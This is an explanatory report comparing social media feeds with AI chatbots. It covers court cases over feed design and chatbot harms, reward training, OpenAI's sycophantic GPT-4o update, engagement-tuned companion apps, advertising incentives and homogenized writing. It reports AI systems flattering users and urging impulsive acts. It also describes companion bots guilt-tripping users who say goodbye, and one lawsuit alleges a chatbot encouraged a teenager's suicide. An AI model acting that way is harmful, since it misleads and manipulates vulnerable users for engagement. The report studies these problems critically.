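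Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that even the narrower reading would allow scrutiny of the model more broadly, from its training data to how it selects and cites sources. OpenAI will also have to include its advertising system in the assessment. Outside researchers will gain the same rights to ChatGPT data as they have to TikTok data, but may find them harder to use. Anyone can ask ChatGPT test questions and record the answers, but to study what it tells real users over months, researchers would need private conversations, which can reveal far more about a person than a list of videos they have watched.

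## How did US courts separate a feed's design from the posts in it?

In the United States, people who blame a feed for harm have mostly gone to court. Their main obstacle there is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields online services from liability for their users' posts. In 1995, a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. That ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all, and Congress passed Section 230 the following year.

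A company that invokes Section 230 generally has to show that it runs an online service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that someone else provided the information. Unlike the EU's protection, Section 230's continues after someone reports a post. So the parents of a girl who saw 900 posts about hopelessness in a month could not win by arguing that Instagram should have removed the posts.

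Lawyers therefore turned to product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design. They had an early success in Lemmon v. Snap (2021). Three young men had died in a car crash at over 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the parents sue because Snap could have made the filter safer without changing anything its users posted. Later plaintiffs applied the same reasoning to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations.

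### Is a recommendation design or speech?

Recommendations are the hardest of these features to fit into the theory. A ranking formula is part of a product's design, but it also selects among other people's posts, as a publisher does.

In Force v. Facebook (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives alleged that Facebook had recommended Hamas's posts to likely sympathisers. The Second Circuit ruled for Facebook, reasoning that a company is still a publisher when it uses algorithms to match posts with readers. The Fourth and Ninth Circuits took a similar view, the Fourth in M.P. v. Meta (2025), a suit over the racist murders at a Charleston church, and the Ninth in the Rohingya case.

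The Third Circuit disagreed in Anderson v. TikTok (2024). TikTok had recommended a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, to a 10-year-old girl, who then died attempting the challenge. Shortly before the ruling, the US Supreme Court had described a platform's selection and arrangement of posts as its own expression in Moody v. NetChoice. The Third Circuit concluded that the recommendation was TikTok's speech, so a law about other people's speech did not protect it.

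But if a recommendation is the platform's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it instead. A New York appeals court accepted this in 2025, when it dismissed suits over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. It reasoned that the companies would win whether the recommendations were their own speech or their users'. This reasoning seems hasty, since companies can be liable for some of their own speech, such as false claims that a product is safe. The Supreme Court also left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A feed ranked purely by predicted engagement would nearly fit that description, though real feeds also include demotions and other judgments about content.

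Courts have also disagreed about simpler features. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge handling the federal addiction lawsuits, assessed each alleged defect separately. She allowed product claims about appearance-altering filters and weak parental controls. She held that Section 230 barred such claims about endless feeds, engagement-based algorithms and the lack of default time limits, because fixing those would mean publishing fewer posts or publishing them differently. She also allowed claims that the companies had failed to warn users of known risks.

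In April 2026, Massachusetts' highest court was more favourable to the plaintiff in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). According to Ward, in *Meta’s Bay State Blues*, the state's complaint named infinite scroll, autoplay and short-lived posts among the features it said exploited young users. The judges unanimously rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the claims concerned "Meta's own conduct" (quoted in News From The States), not information from third parties. Goldman, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, objects that the decision severely limits Section 230 in Massachusetts, or perhaps eliminates it there.

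The critics have a point that design and content are closely connected. Infinite scroll does harm only when the feed contains posts that people want to see, but the same posts might do less harm on pages that end. If the harm requires both the posts and the scroll, there is no good answer to which one caused it, and the courts are deciding which cause a company can be liable for.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided Meta's appeal against Gonzalez Rogers's rulings but avoided deciding whether Section 230 covers design features, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) notes. The court held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and doesn't protect a company from being sued, so Meta can't appeal on this ground until a case ends. More than 3,000 federal lawsuits could continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court*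 (2026). The digital rights group EFF fears that services facing longer and costlier lawsuits will take down users' speech in response to spurious threats.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of the addiction cases to reach a jury ended in Los Angeles in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old called Kaley, said that she had been hooked on social media since childhood and that this had made her existing mental health problems worse. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as the defendants.

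Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the companies often objected during the five-week trial that questions were straying into content. YouTube also argued that it isn't a social media platform.

The jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

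Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July, with their arguments to follow, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

The test cases that followed in Los Angeles produced no second verdict. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district selected settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Another trial, with two teenage plaintiffs, reached jury selection in late October. Meta settled with one plaintiff a few days before jury selection began and with the second plaintiff two days after. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to CBS News'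 *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*.

New Mexico has gone further against Meta. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in the state found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a $375 million penalty, which Meta said it would appeal. In October, in a separate case, a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found it had misled Facebook users about the privacy of their data and its handling of hate speech. Meta plans to appeal that too. A claim that a company misled its users is about the company's own statements, so it largely avoids the argument over whether a feature is design or publishing.

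### What Meta agreed to change

State attorneys general took Meta to federal trial on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later. Forty-seven states joined, all except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. Meta guaranteed $12 billion over ten years. It will owe roughly $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent obligations, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

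The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18, few of which affect ranking.

| Term | Does it change the ranking? |
|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit, unless a parent lifts it | No |
| Block from midnight to 6 am, unless a parent lifts it | No |
| By default, no notifications from 10 pm to 7 am, or from 8 am to 3 pm during the school year | No |
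| No display of like or reaction counts | No |
| No filters that imitate cosmetic procedures | No |
| A response to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours | No, this is item-level moderation |
| An option to use a non-personalized feed | Yes, for teenagers who choose it |
| Meta must maintain, review and improve its existing content safety measures for teenagers | Perhaps, where those measures limit what the feed recommends |

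A time limit can still reduce cumulative exposure. Suppose a girl sees 300 posts in three hours each day, and 10% of them are about hopelessness. A two-hour limit would cut the number of those posts she sees each month from 900 to 600. They would still make up 10% of her feed, and she could spend the third hour on TikTok. If Meta's rivals accept similar terms, the default limit falls to one hour, which would cut the monthly number to 300.

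Jennifer King of Stanford pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll. Teenagers also keep the personalized feed unless they switch it off. Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law brings cases against technology companies, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too much on parents and leaves in place "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving". That criticism seems fair, since the case was about compulsive use.

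In other respects the states got more than they could easily have won in court. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that a product claim couldn't demand default time limits or nighttime blocks, but the agreement she signed includes both. Meta also agreed to hide like counts. The Ninth Circuit had blocked a California rule requiring platforms to hide them from minors because it found that the rule regulated content, according to Particle.news' *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds California Law Curbing ‘Addictive’ Social Media Feeds*.

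Meta has six months from late August to make the product changes, according to PPC Land (2026). An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can take concerns to the states. But the audit reports will apparently be confidential, so outside researchers may never learn whether the changes helped anyone.

### What the outcomes show about cause

In the Los Angeles case, a jury heard weeks of evidence about one woman and concluded that the companies' negligence was probably a substantial factor in her harm. Under California law, a substantial factor must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause. Meta's response that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" therefore doesn't really address the finding.

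The verdict doesn't show how many other teenagers the same features harm. If a design seriously harmed one user in a thousand and helped the rest, a jury could still correctly find for that one user. The verdict also doesn't isolate the ranking system's role, since jurors could have found negligence from autoplay, notifications and poor warnings together. And they couldn't observe what Kaley's life would have been like without Instagram or YouTube, the comparison that experiments on teenagers try to approximate.

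The settlement is much weaker evidence about cause. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. A company that saw a 10% chance of losing $200 billion would face an expected loss of $20 billion, and could reasonably pay $17 billion to avoid that risk even if it believed its product was harmless. Settlements also stop trials that might have tested the evidence in public.

### When the company's own system wrote the words

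Lawsuits over chatbots differ legally from those over feeds because the company's own model wrote the answer. Section 230 protects a company from liability for information that someone else provided, and it counts anyone even partly responsible for creating the information as a provider. A company might still claim protection when its chatbot repeats a web page almost word for word, but that defence seems weak for a conversation the model composed.

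The first prominent case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had close ties to it. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, but not about the ideas it expressed.

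The distinction between design and content came up again even without Section 230, and it is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a feed. Autoplay works the same way whatever the next video is. A chatbot's tendency to act as a teenager's lover, or to keep a distressed user talking, may come from design choices, but users encounter it only in the chatbot's words.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and others by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so those cases produced no verdict on whether the conversations caused the harm.

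In the best-known case against OpenAI, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued the company in California that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discussed methods with him, and that OpenAI had designed it to foster dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that he had misused the service and had been at risk before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions and other psychological harm. The suits were still pending at the start of 2026.

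The Raine complaint is partly about a failure to act on a pattern. Raine's parents alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and that the rate had risen from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but that nothing had ended the conversations. If that is accurate, OpenAI's software could judge single messages, but the company made too little use of the trend.

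These cases also have better records than most cases about feeds. Instagram couldn't tell the Molly Russell inquest everything she had viewed, whereas a saved chat history contains both sides of the conversation. A jury could read how the answers changed over months, though it would still have to judge what the user would have done without them.

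## Are chatbots tuned for engagement in the way feeds are?

Adam Raine's parents alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to foster dependence. Unlike a feed, an assistant has no posts to rank, so a company that wanted people to use it more would have to change how the assistant writes or the app around it.

### How ratings shape an assistant

An assistant begins as a base model, which predicts the next word in a text. Developers first train it to imitate good answers. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the scoring comes from a reward model, a second model that learns which of two answers human or AI raters prefer. Developers fit the reward model's score r so that:

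P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two scores are equal, raters should split evenly. If A scores 2 points higher, about 88% of raters should prefer it.

The assistant's training then usually tries to maximise:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a request and y is the answer. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the assistant's earlier version, π₀. KL measures how far the trained assistant π has drifted, and β sets how heavily that drift counts against the reward. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. Without the penalty, training can produce strange, bad answers that score well.

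A company can combine several scores into a weighted sum, r = Σₖ wₖ · rₖ, where wₖ is the weight given to score rₖ. A feed's ranking formula has the same form, and in both cases people at the company choose the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the things OpenAI takes into account: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written guidelines, and whether users like them.

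In an invented example, someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The weight on quality is 1, β is 0.2, and the starting version flatters 20% of the time. The best solution to the objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, which gives:

| Weight on user approval | Reward, candid answer | Reward, flattering answer | How often the trained assistant flatters |
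|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 29% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 83% |

With β at 1 instead of 0.2, the last figure would be 31%, because the assistant would stay closer to its starting point.

Unlike feed ranking, reward training happens before anyone asks a question, and it changes a single model that then writes for everyone. A platform can reset a ranking weight and the posts will reorder at the next refresh, but a company that has trained on a bad reward has to retrain the model or go back to an old one. The training objective also has no built-in engagement term, and maximises whatever the reward r measures.

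A chatbot can become tuned for engagement through the reward r, if the company rewards answers that keep people talking. It can also happen later, when the company tests several finished versions on real users and keeps the one they return to most. If the company repeated that choice at every update, it could end up with a more engaging assistant even if it trained only for accuracy. Product features such as reminders, suggested follow-up questions and a memory of past chats can also increase engagement without any change to the model.

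### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, which had become ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. Users quickly complained of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the facts support. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

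By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, and the restoration took about a day.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May it gave a more detailed account. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The same thing happens in the table as the weight on approval rises, though OpenAI published neither the weights on its reward signals nor a measure of how sycophantic the model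 became.

The update had generally done well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of requests, and in a live test on a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's guidelines discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company weighed a few testers' concerns against the positive results and released the update.

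Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, report that OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful for the live test with users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep the conversation going. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it looks at in live tests, but doesn't say that return visits counted in HH's favour.

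If the employees are right, OpenAI considered engagement mainly when choosing between versions. The thumbs signal measures approval, not engagement, since people can like an answer and close the app. But approval and return visits favoured the same version, and OpenAI could not have used either to detect flattery that users enjoyed.

The bad version was live for only about four days, so it can't explain harms that built up over months, but earlier versions might. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored was one of those its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic, and that the company kept it for its gains in maths, science and coding.

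A Wall Street Journal report, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, traces the reliance on user feedback further back. ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day which of two answers they preferred, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Versions with a lot of this training were not much better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. The approach also increased ChatGPT's daily users, a rise that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Some staff warned that overusing this feedback could make the model unsafe.

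After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when live tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The promise about blocking releases matters most, because in April the company overruled the testers' warning. But outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps this promise, since they don't hear about releases it blocks, or about warnings it overrules unless there is a scandal.

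### Chatbots built to keep people talking

The clearest evidence of deliberate engagement tuning comes from companion apps, where people chat with invented friends, partners or fictional characters. Chai Research, which makes one of these apps, published its method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The paper argues that a social chatbot should above all be engaging and entertaining.

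Chai trained a reward model on records of users' behaviour rather than on people's ratings of answers. The simplest version labelled a reply as engaging if the user answered it. The chatbot then wrote four possible replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. This is very close to how a feed works, except that the chatbot wrote all the candidates.

Chai tested three versions of the reward model for 30 days, each on a separate group of new users, and compared them with a chatbot that had no reward model. Users could ask for a different reply if they disliked the first, which gave the company a second signal.

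| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back. The margins of error on the return figures are about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first row and the other two is probably real. A reply can provoke an answer because it is annoying or confusing, and people who get many such replies may give up on the app. "Engagement" therefore covers at least two targets, conversation length and retention, which can conflict, so a company that cares about retention has some reason not to try to lengthen conversations.

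When Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would earn the top rating of four stars, conversations grew by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. So training on approval, as OpenAI did, doesn't necessarily make chats longer. But the model was small by today's standards and used in an entertainment app, and Chai didn't measure whether users were better or worse off.

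A later study, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), tested how such apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then sent a prewritten goodbye, repeating this 200 times on each of six apps. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something the user would miss.

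| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five average 37.4%. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let people leave.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other tactics also kept people chatting longer, including a message in which the chatbot described grabbing the user by the arm. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while the pushier ones made people angry enough to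 answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

These effects are strong, but the outcome is small, and 82 extra seconds does not amount to addiction. Another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, which fits Chai's finding that longer chats do not necessarily mean loyal users.

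The audit also can't show why the apps respond this way. De Freitas and colleagues see it as part of the apps' default behaviour and suspect a commercial motive, which all five apps have. But users create the characters on some of these apps, and a model that has learned from romantic fiction might produce a clinging lover even if nobody at the company wanted one. The result is much the same for the user, but it would take internal documents or training data to tell whether the tuning was deliberate. The study also deliberately left out general assistants such as ChatGPT because, unlike companion apps, they don't sell a relationship.

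### Time spent and return visits

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It introduced reminders that suggest a break during long sessions. OpenAI also wrote that it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

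Two months later, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the company was under more competitive pressure than ever. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He also wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. In December Altman declared a "code red" and asked for "better use of user signals". Training on such signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. In the report that Low reposted, a spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The company also said it had adjusted its training so that such feedback wouldn't carry too much weight.

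The policy and the target are compatible. Total use is roughly the number of users, times the number of days each one returns, times the length of each visit. OpenAI says it isn't interested in the length of visits, and it sets goals for the number of users and how often they return. Someone who asks for one recipe a day and someone who spends four hours a day confiding in ChatGPT each count as one daily user, so a target for daily users gives staff no reason to turn the first person into the second.

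It does give them a reason to make ChatGPT a habit, and a return visit is an ambiguous sign. People go back to a good dictionary because it helps them, but they may also go back to a flatterer. HH scored well on return visits, so OpenAI's preferred measure failed in the case outsiders know most about.

The break reminder is a modest counterweight. In OpenAI's illustration it offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so the user decides whether to stop, as with Instagram's notification to teenagers who dwell on one topic. OpenAI could easily test whether the reminder shortens the longest sessions, but it reported no results in the post. Personalization may work in the other direction. Altman asked for more of it in his December memo. Some doctors and victims' advocates suspect that a chatbot that remembers past conversations and mirrors a user's tone has made some people's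 mental health problems worse.

### What advertising changes

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, on the free version and the $8-a-month Go subscription. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised that ads would not influence answers and repeated that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Labeled ads would appear below answers. OpenAI would not show them to users it believed to be under 18, or near subjects such as health, mental health and politics.

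OpenAI's ad business grew quickly, reaching annualized revenue of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, ads had reached 89 countries (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). OpenAI picks ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads, according to Battelle's *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026). A language model selects candidate ads based on the chat, but this system runs separately from the one that writes the answer, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

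Advertising can make an extra answer profitable for a chatbot company. A subscriber who sees no ads pays a fixed monthly fee, so each extra answer reduces the company's profit by the cost of producing it. A free user who sees ads brings in revenue with each answer, so an extra answer adds to profit if the ads earn more than it costs. Suppose an answer costs half a cent to produce and its ads earn 0.8 cents. If a free user goes from 600 answers a month to 900, the company's monthly profit on that user rises from $1.80 to $2.70. The same increase by a subscriber who pays $20 a month lowers the profit from $17 to $15.50.

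These prices are invented, but real advertising revenue still looks small. Spread across more than a billion weekly users, $1 billion a year is less than a dollar each, though many of them see no ads. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year, so persuading one user in a hundred to subscribe would bring in about as much per year as all the advertising did at its August rate.

The rules on where ads may appear also affect the incentives. Under them, answers in a three-hour conversation about loneliness shouldn't carry ads, while someone comparing mattresses is worth a good deal in ad revenue after two questions. The direct incentive is therefore to attract more shopping questions, which is a different worry from dependence. A habit of talking to ChatGPT about everything would still help revenue, because it would bring in shopping questions too.

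Critics doubt that the promises will last. Battelle expects the system eventually to make Instagram "look tame", and points out that OpenAI reserved the right to add new ad formats and "objectives". *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and those that align the model. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust.

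The separation would stop an advertiser from buying a more favorable answer about its mattresses, but the company could still choose whichever version of the model people use most, because that choice requires no contact between the two systems.

### How strong is the motive?

The argument that assistants differ from feeds is largely financial. Social media platforms earn money from attention, while OpenAI also sells subscriptions, business services and developer access. Each answer costs money to compute. People at work want to finish a task, so a chatbot that wasted their time would lose them to a rival.

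However, work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumers' ChatGPT requests, and requests for advice overtook requests for writing, according to OpenAI data reported in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). The data don't cover the business versions, where the argument from work remains strong.

Subscriptions are also a weaker safeguard than they look. They remove the reason to prolong a chat but reward anything that stops people from cancelling, and attachment is very effective at that. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and one wrote that the upgrade had "killed off" a friend. OpenAI then brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

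Competition seems to have mattered more than advertising so far. Altman's code red memo came before ChatGPT had any ads and postponed the plan to introduce them (Fortune, 2025). Palazzolo and Drew report in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* that OpenAI's leaders had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that the company fell short. A company in that position has a motive to please users however it earns its money.

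On this evidence, some companion apps have been tuned much as feeds are, and Chai said so openly. There is good evidence that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on what users liked and weighed how often they came back, but little evidence that it tried to make conversations longer. OpenAI could clear up much of the remaining doubt by publishing the return rate and sycophancy score of every version that reaches a live test. In April 2025 it had return rates but had not yet made sycophancy scores a condition of release.

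## Does it matter that users ask an assistant but are served a feed?

A feed is a "push" service because it chooses what to show people as soon as they open the app, without being asked. An assistant is mostly "pull", since it responds to users' questions. A company can tune either for engagement, but there is a reasonable argument that pull is safer.

With an assistant, the user sets the topic, whereas a feed can show her a week of dieting videos because she paused on one. She can also stop whenever she likes, since nothing new appears until she asks. A girl can see 900 posts about hopelessness in a month just by scrolling, but she would have to write 900 questions to get that many answers about it from an assistant.

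This argument assumes that the danger lies mainly in what services choose for people rather than what people choose for themselves. Researchers have tested that assumption for political news on Google Search and YouTube.

### What people choose and what services offer

For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022; published in *Nature* in 2023), Robertson, Green and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The extension saved the search results shown on their screens, and the researchers also recorded which results people clicked and which sites they visited overall. The published study covers 102,114 pages of results from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020, according to Northeastern University.

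Each news site had a score from −1 to 1, where −1 meant only Democrats in a large Twitter panel shared it and 1 meant only Republicans did. The table gives the gap in scores between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the results Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News in the results people clicked | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

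In 2020, the gap in search results was about as large as the difference between The Washington Post and The New York Times, while the gap in overall visits was closer to the difference between Fox News and Breitbart. Differences in people's searches and demographics largely explained the gap in search results. Visits to unreliable news were rare, and about 12% of participants made 90% of them in both years.

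Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices matter more than Google's algorithm. The last row overstates this because it includes links that people followed from social media feeds. The first two rows are a cleaner comparison because they cover only the results Google showed people and the ones they clicked. The clicks were still more partisan than the results. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, warned in Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* that the findings don't let platforms like Google "off the hook".

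Google Search may even make news sites' audiences slightly more politically mixed. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and measured how much the positions of each news site's visitors varied. The average variance was 3.59 for visits through Google Search and 2.92 for other visits.

YouTube recommends videos that users didn't ask for, so it offers a comparison with systems that respond to requests. Studies of browsing records found that, on average, people did not watch more radical videos as the months passed or as long sessions went on. But those records don't show what YouTube recommended or what people would have watched without recommendations.

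In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) built automated accounts that copied real people's viewing. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, 93 of them heavy in far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos from it. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage.

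On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the number of far-right videos in the history. Twenty more far-right videos widened the difference by roughly half to three-quarters of a standard deviation.

A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone's viewing changes. Bots watched far-right videos and then switched to moderate ones. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

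These results apply only to YouTube after it changed its recommendations in 2019, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. A person's history also isn't a pure record of preference, since they may have found some of those videos through recommendations, and earlier recommendations may have shaped their tastes. A bot that picks at random from the sidebar doesn't behave like a person who picks the angriest of thirty videos.

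Both studies concern search and video, so they are only indirect evidence about assistants. But people's choices were more partisan than what either service offered them, which counts somewhat against the view that it is safer when users request content rather than being served it. An assistant may also be more accommodating than a search engine. Google answers a leading question with a page of links, some of which may contradict the user's view, but a sycophantic assistant could give a single answer that agrees with it.

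### Similar answers to millions of people

Even if every user asks a sensible question and gets a good answer, the answers may be too similar. Researchers call this homogenization and have mostly studied it in writing.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, reviews the main experiments. In one, Padmakumar and He asked people to write argumentative essays with or without a language model. Different people's essays became more alike when they wrote with a model trained on human feedback, but not when they used a model without that training. This suggests that training on people's preferences may be part of the cause.

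Doshi and Hauser gave some short-story writers ideas from an AI model. Those writers' stories were individually better but more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues found the same convergence in brainstorming, where people who used a language model felt more productive but came up with more similar ideas as a group. A rater who read the stories one at a time would have preferred the ones written with AI and missed their similarity, which is only visible when the stories are compared.

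In 2025 Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha reported that AI suggestions pushed Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 everyday texts and found that language models preserved the core content but made the texts more uniform and less complex. Switching assistants may not help much, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) notes that style converges even when people use models from different companies. It also cites evidence that students who struggle with writing are more likely to adopt AI text wholesale, so the effect may be strongest among the least confident writers.

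Researchers disagree about how to measure whether assistants make writing more alike. They often turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how closely two lists point in the same direction. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) objects that this measure responds first to text length. If assistants make everyone's essays about equally long, the essays could score as more alike even if their ideas differ as much as before. Comparing only texts of the same length would partly fix this. Burtch (2026) argues that AI homogenizes syntax but not necessarily meaning.

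The evidence seems stronger for style than for ideas, though two of the experiments did concern ideas. How much the similarity between answers matters depends on the task. A million people asking how to descale a kettle should get much the same answer, but they would probably be better off with different answers if they were asking for a plot or a research question.

### When everyone gets the same mistake

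People who rely on one assistant may also make the same mistakes. Let n people each ask a question, and let p be the chance that a source gives a wrong answer. If each person consults a separate, independent source, the number of people misled has:

expected value = np, variance = np(1 − p)

If everyone consults one source that gives all of them the same answer, then either everyone is misled or nobody is:

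expected value = np, variance = n²p(1 − p)

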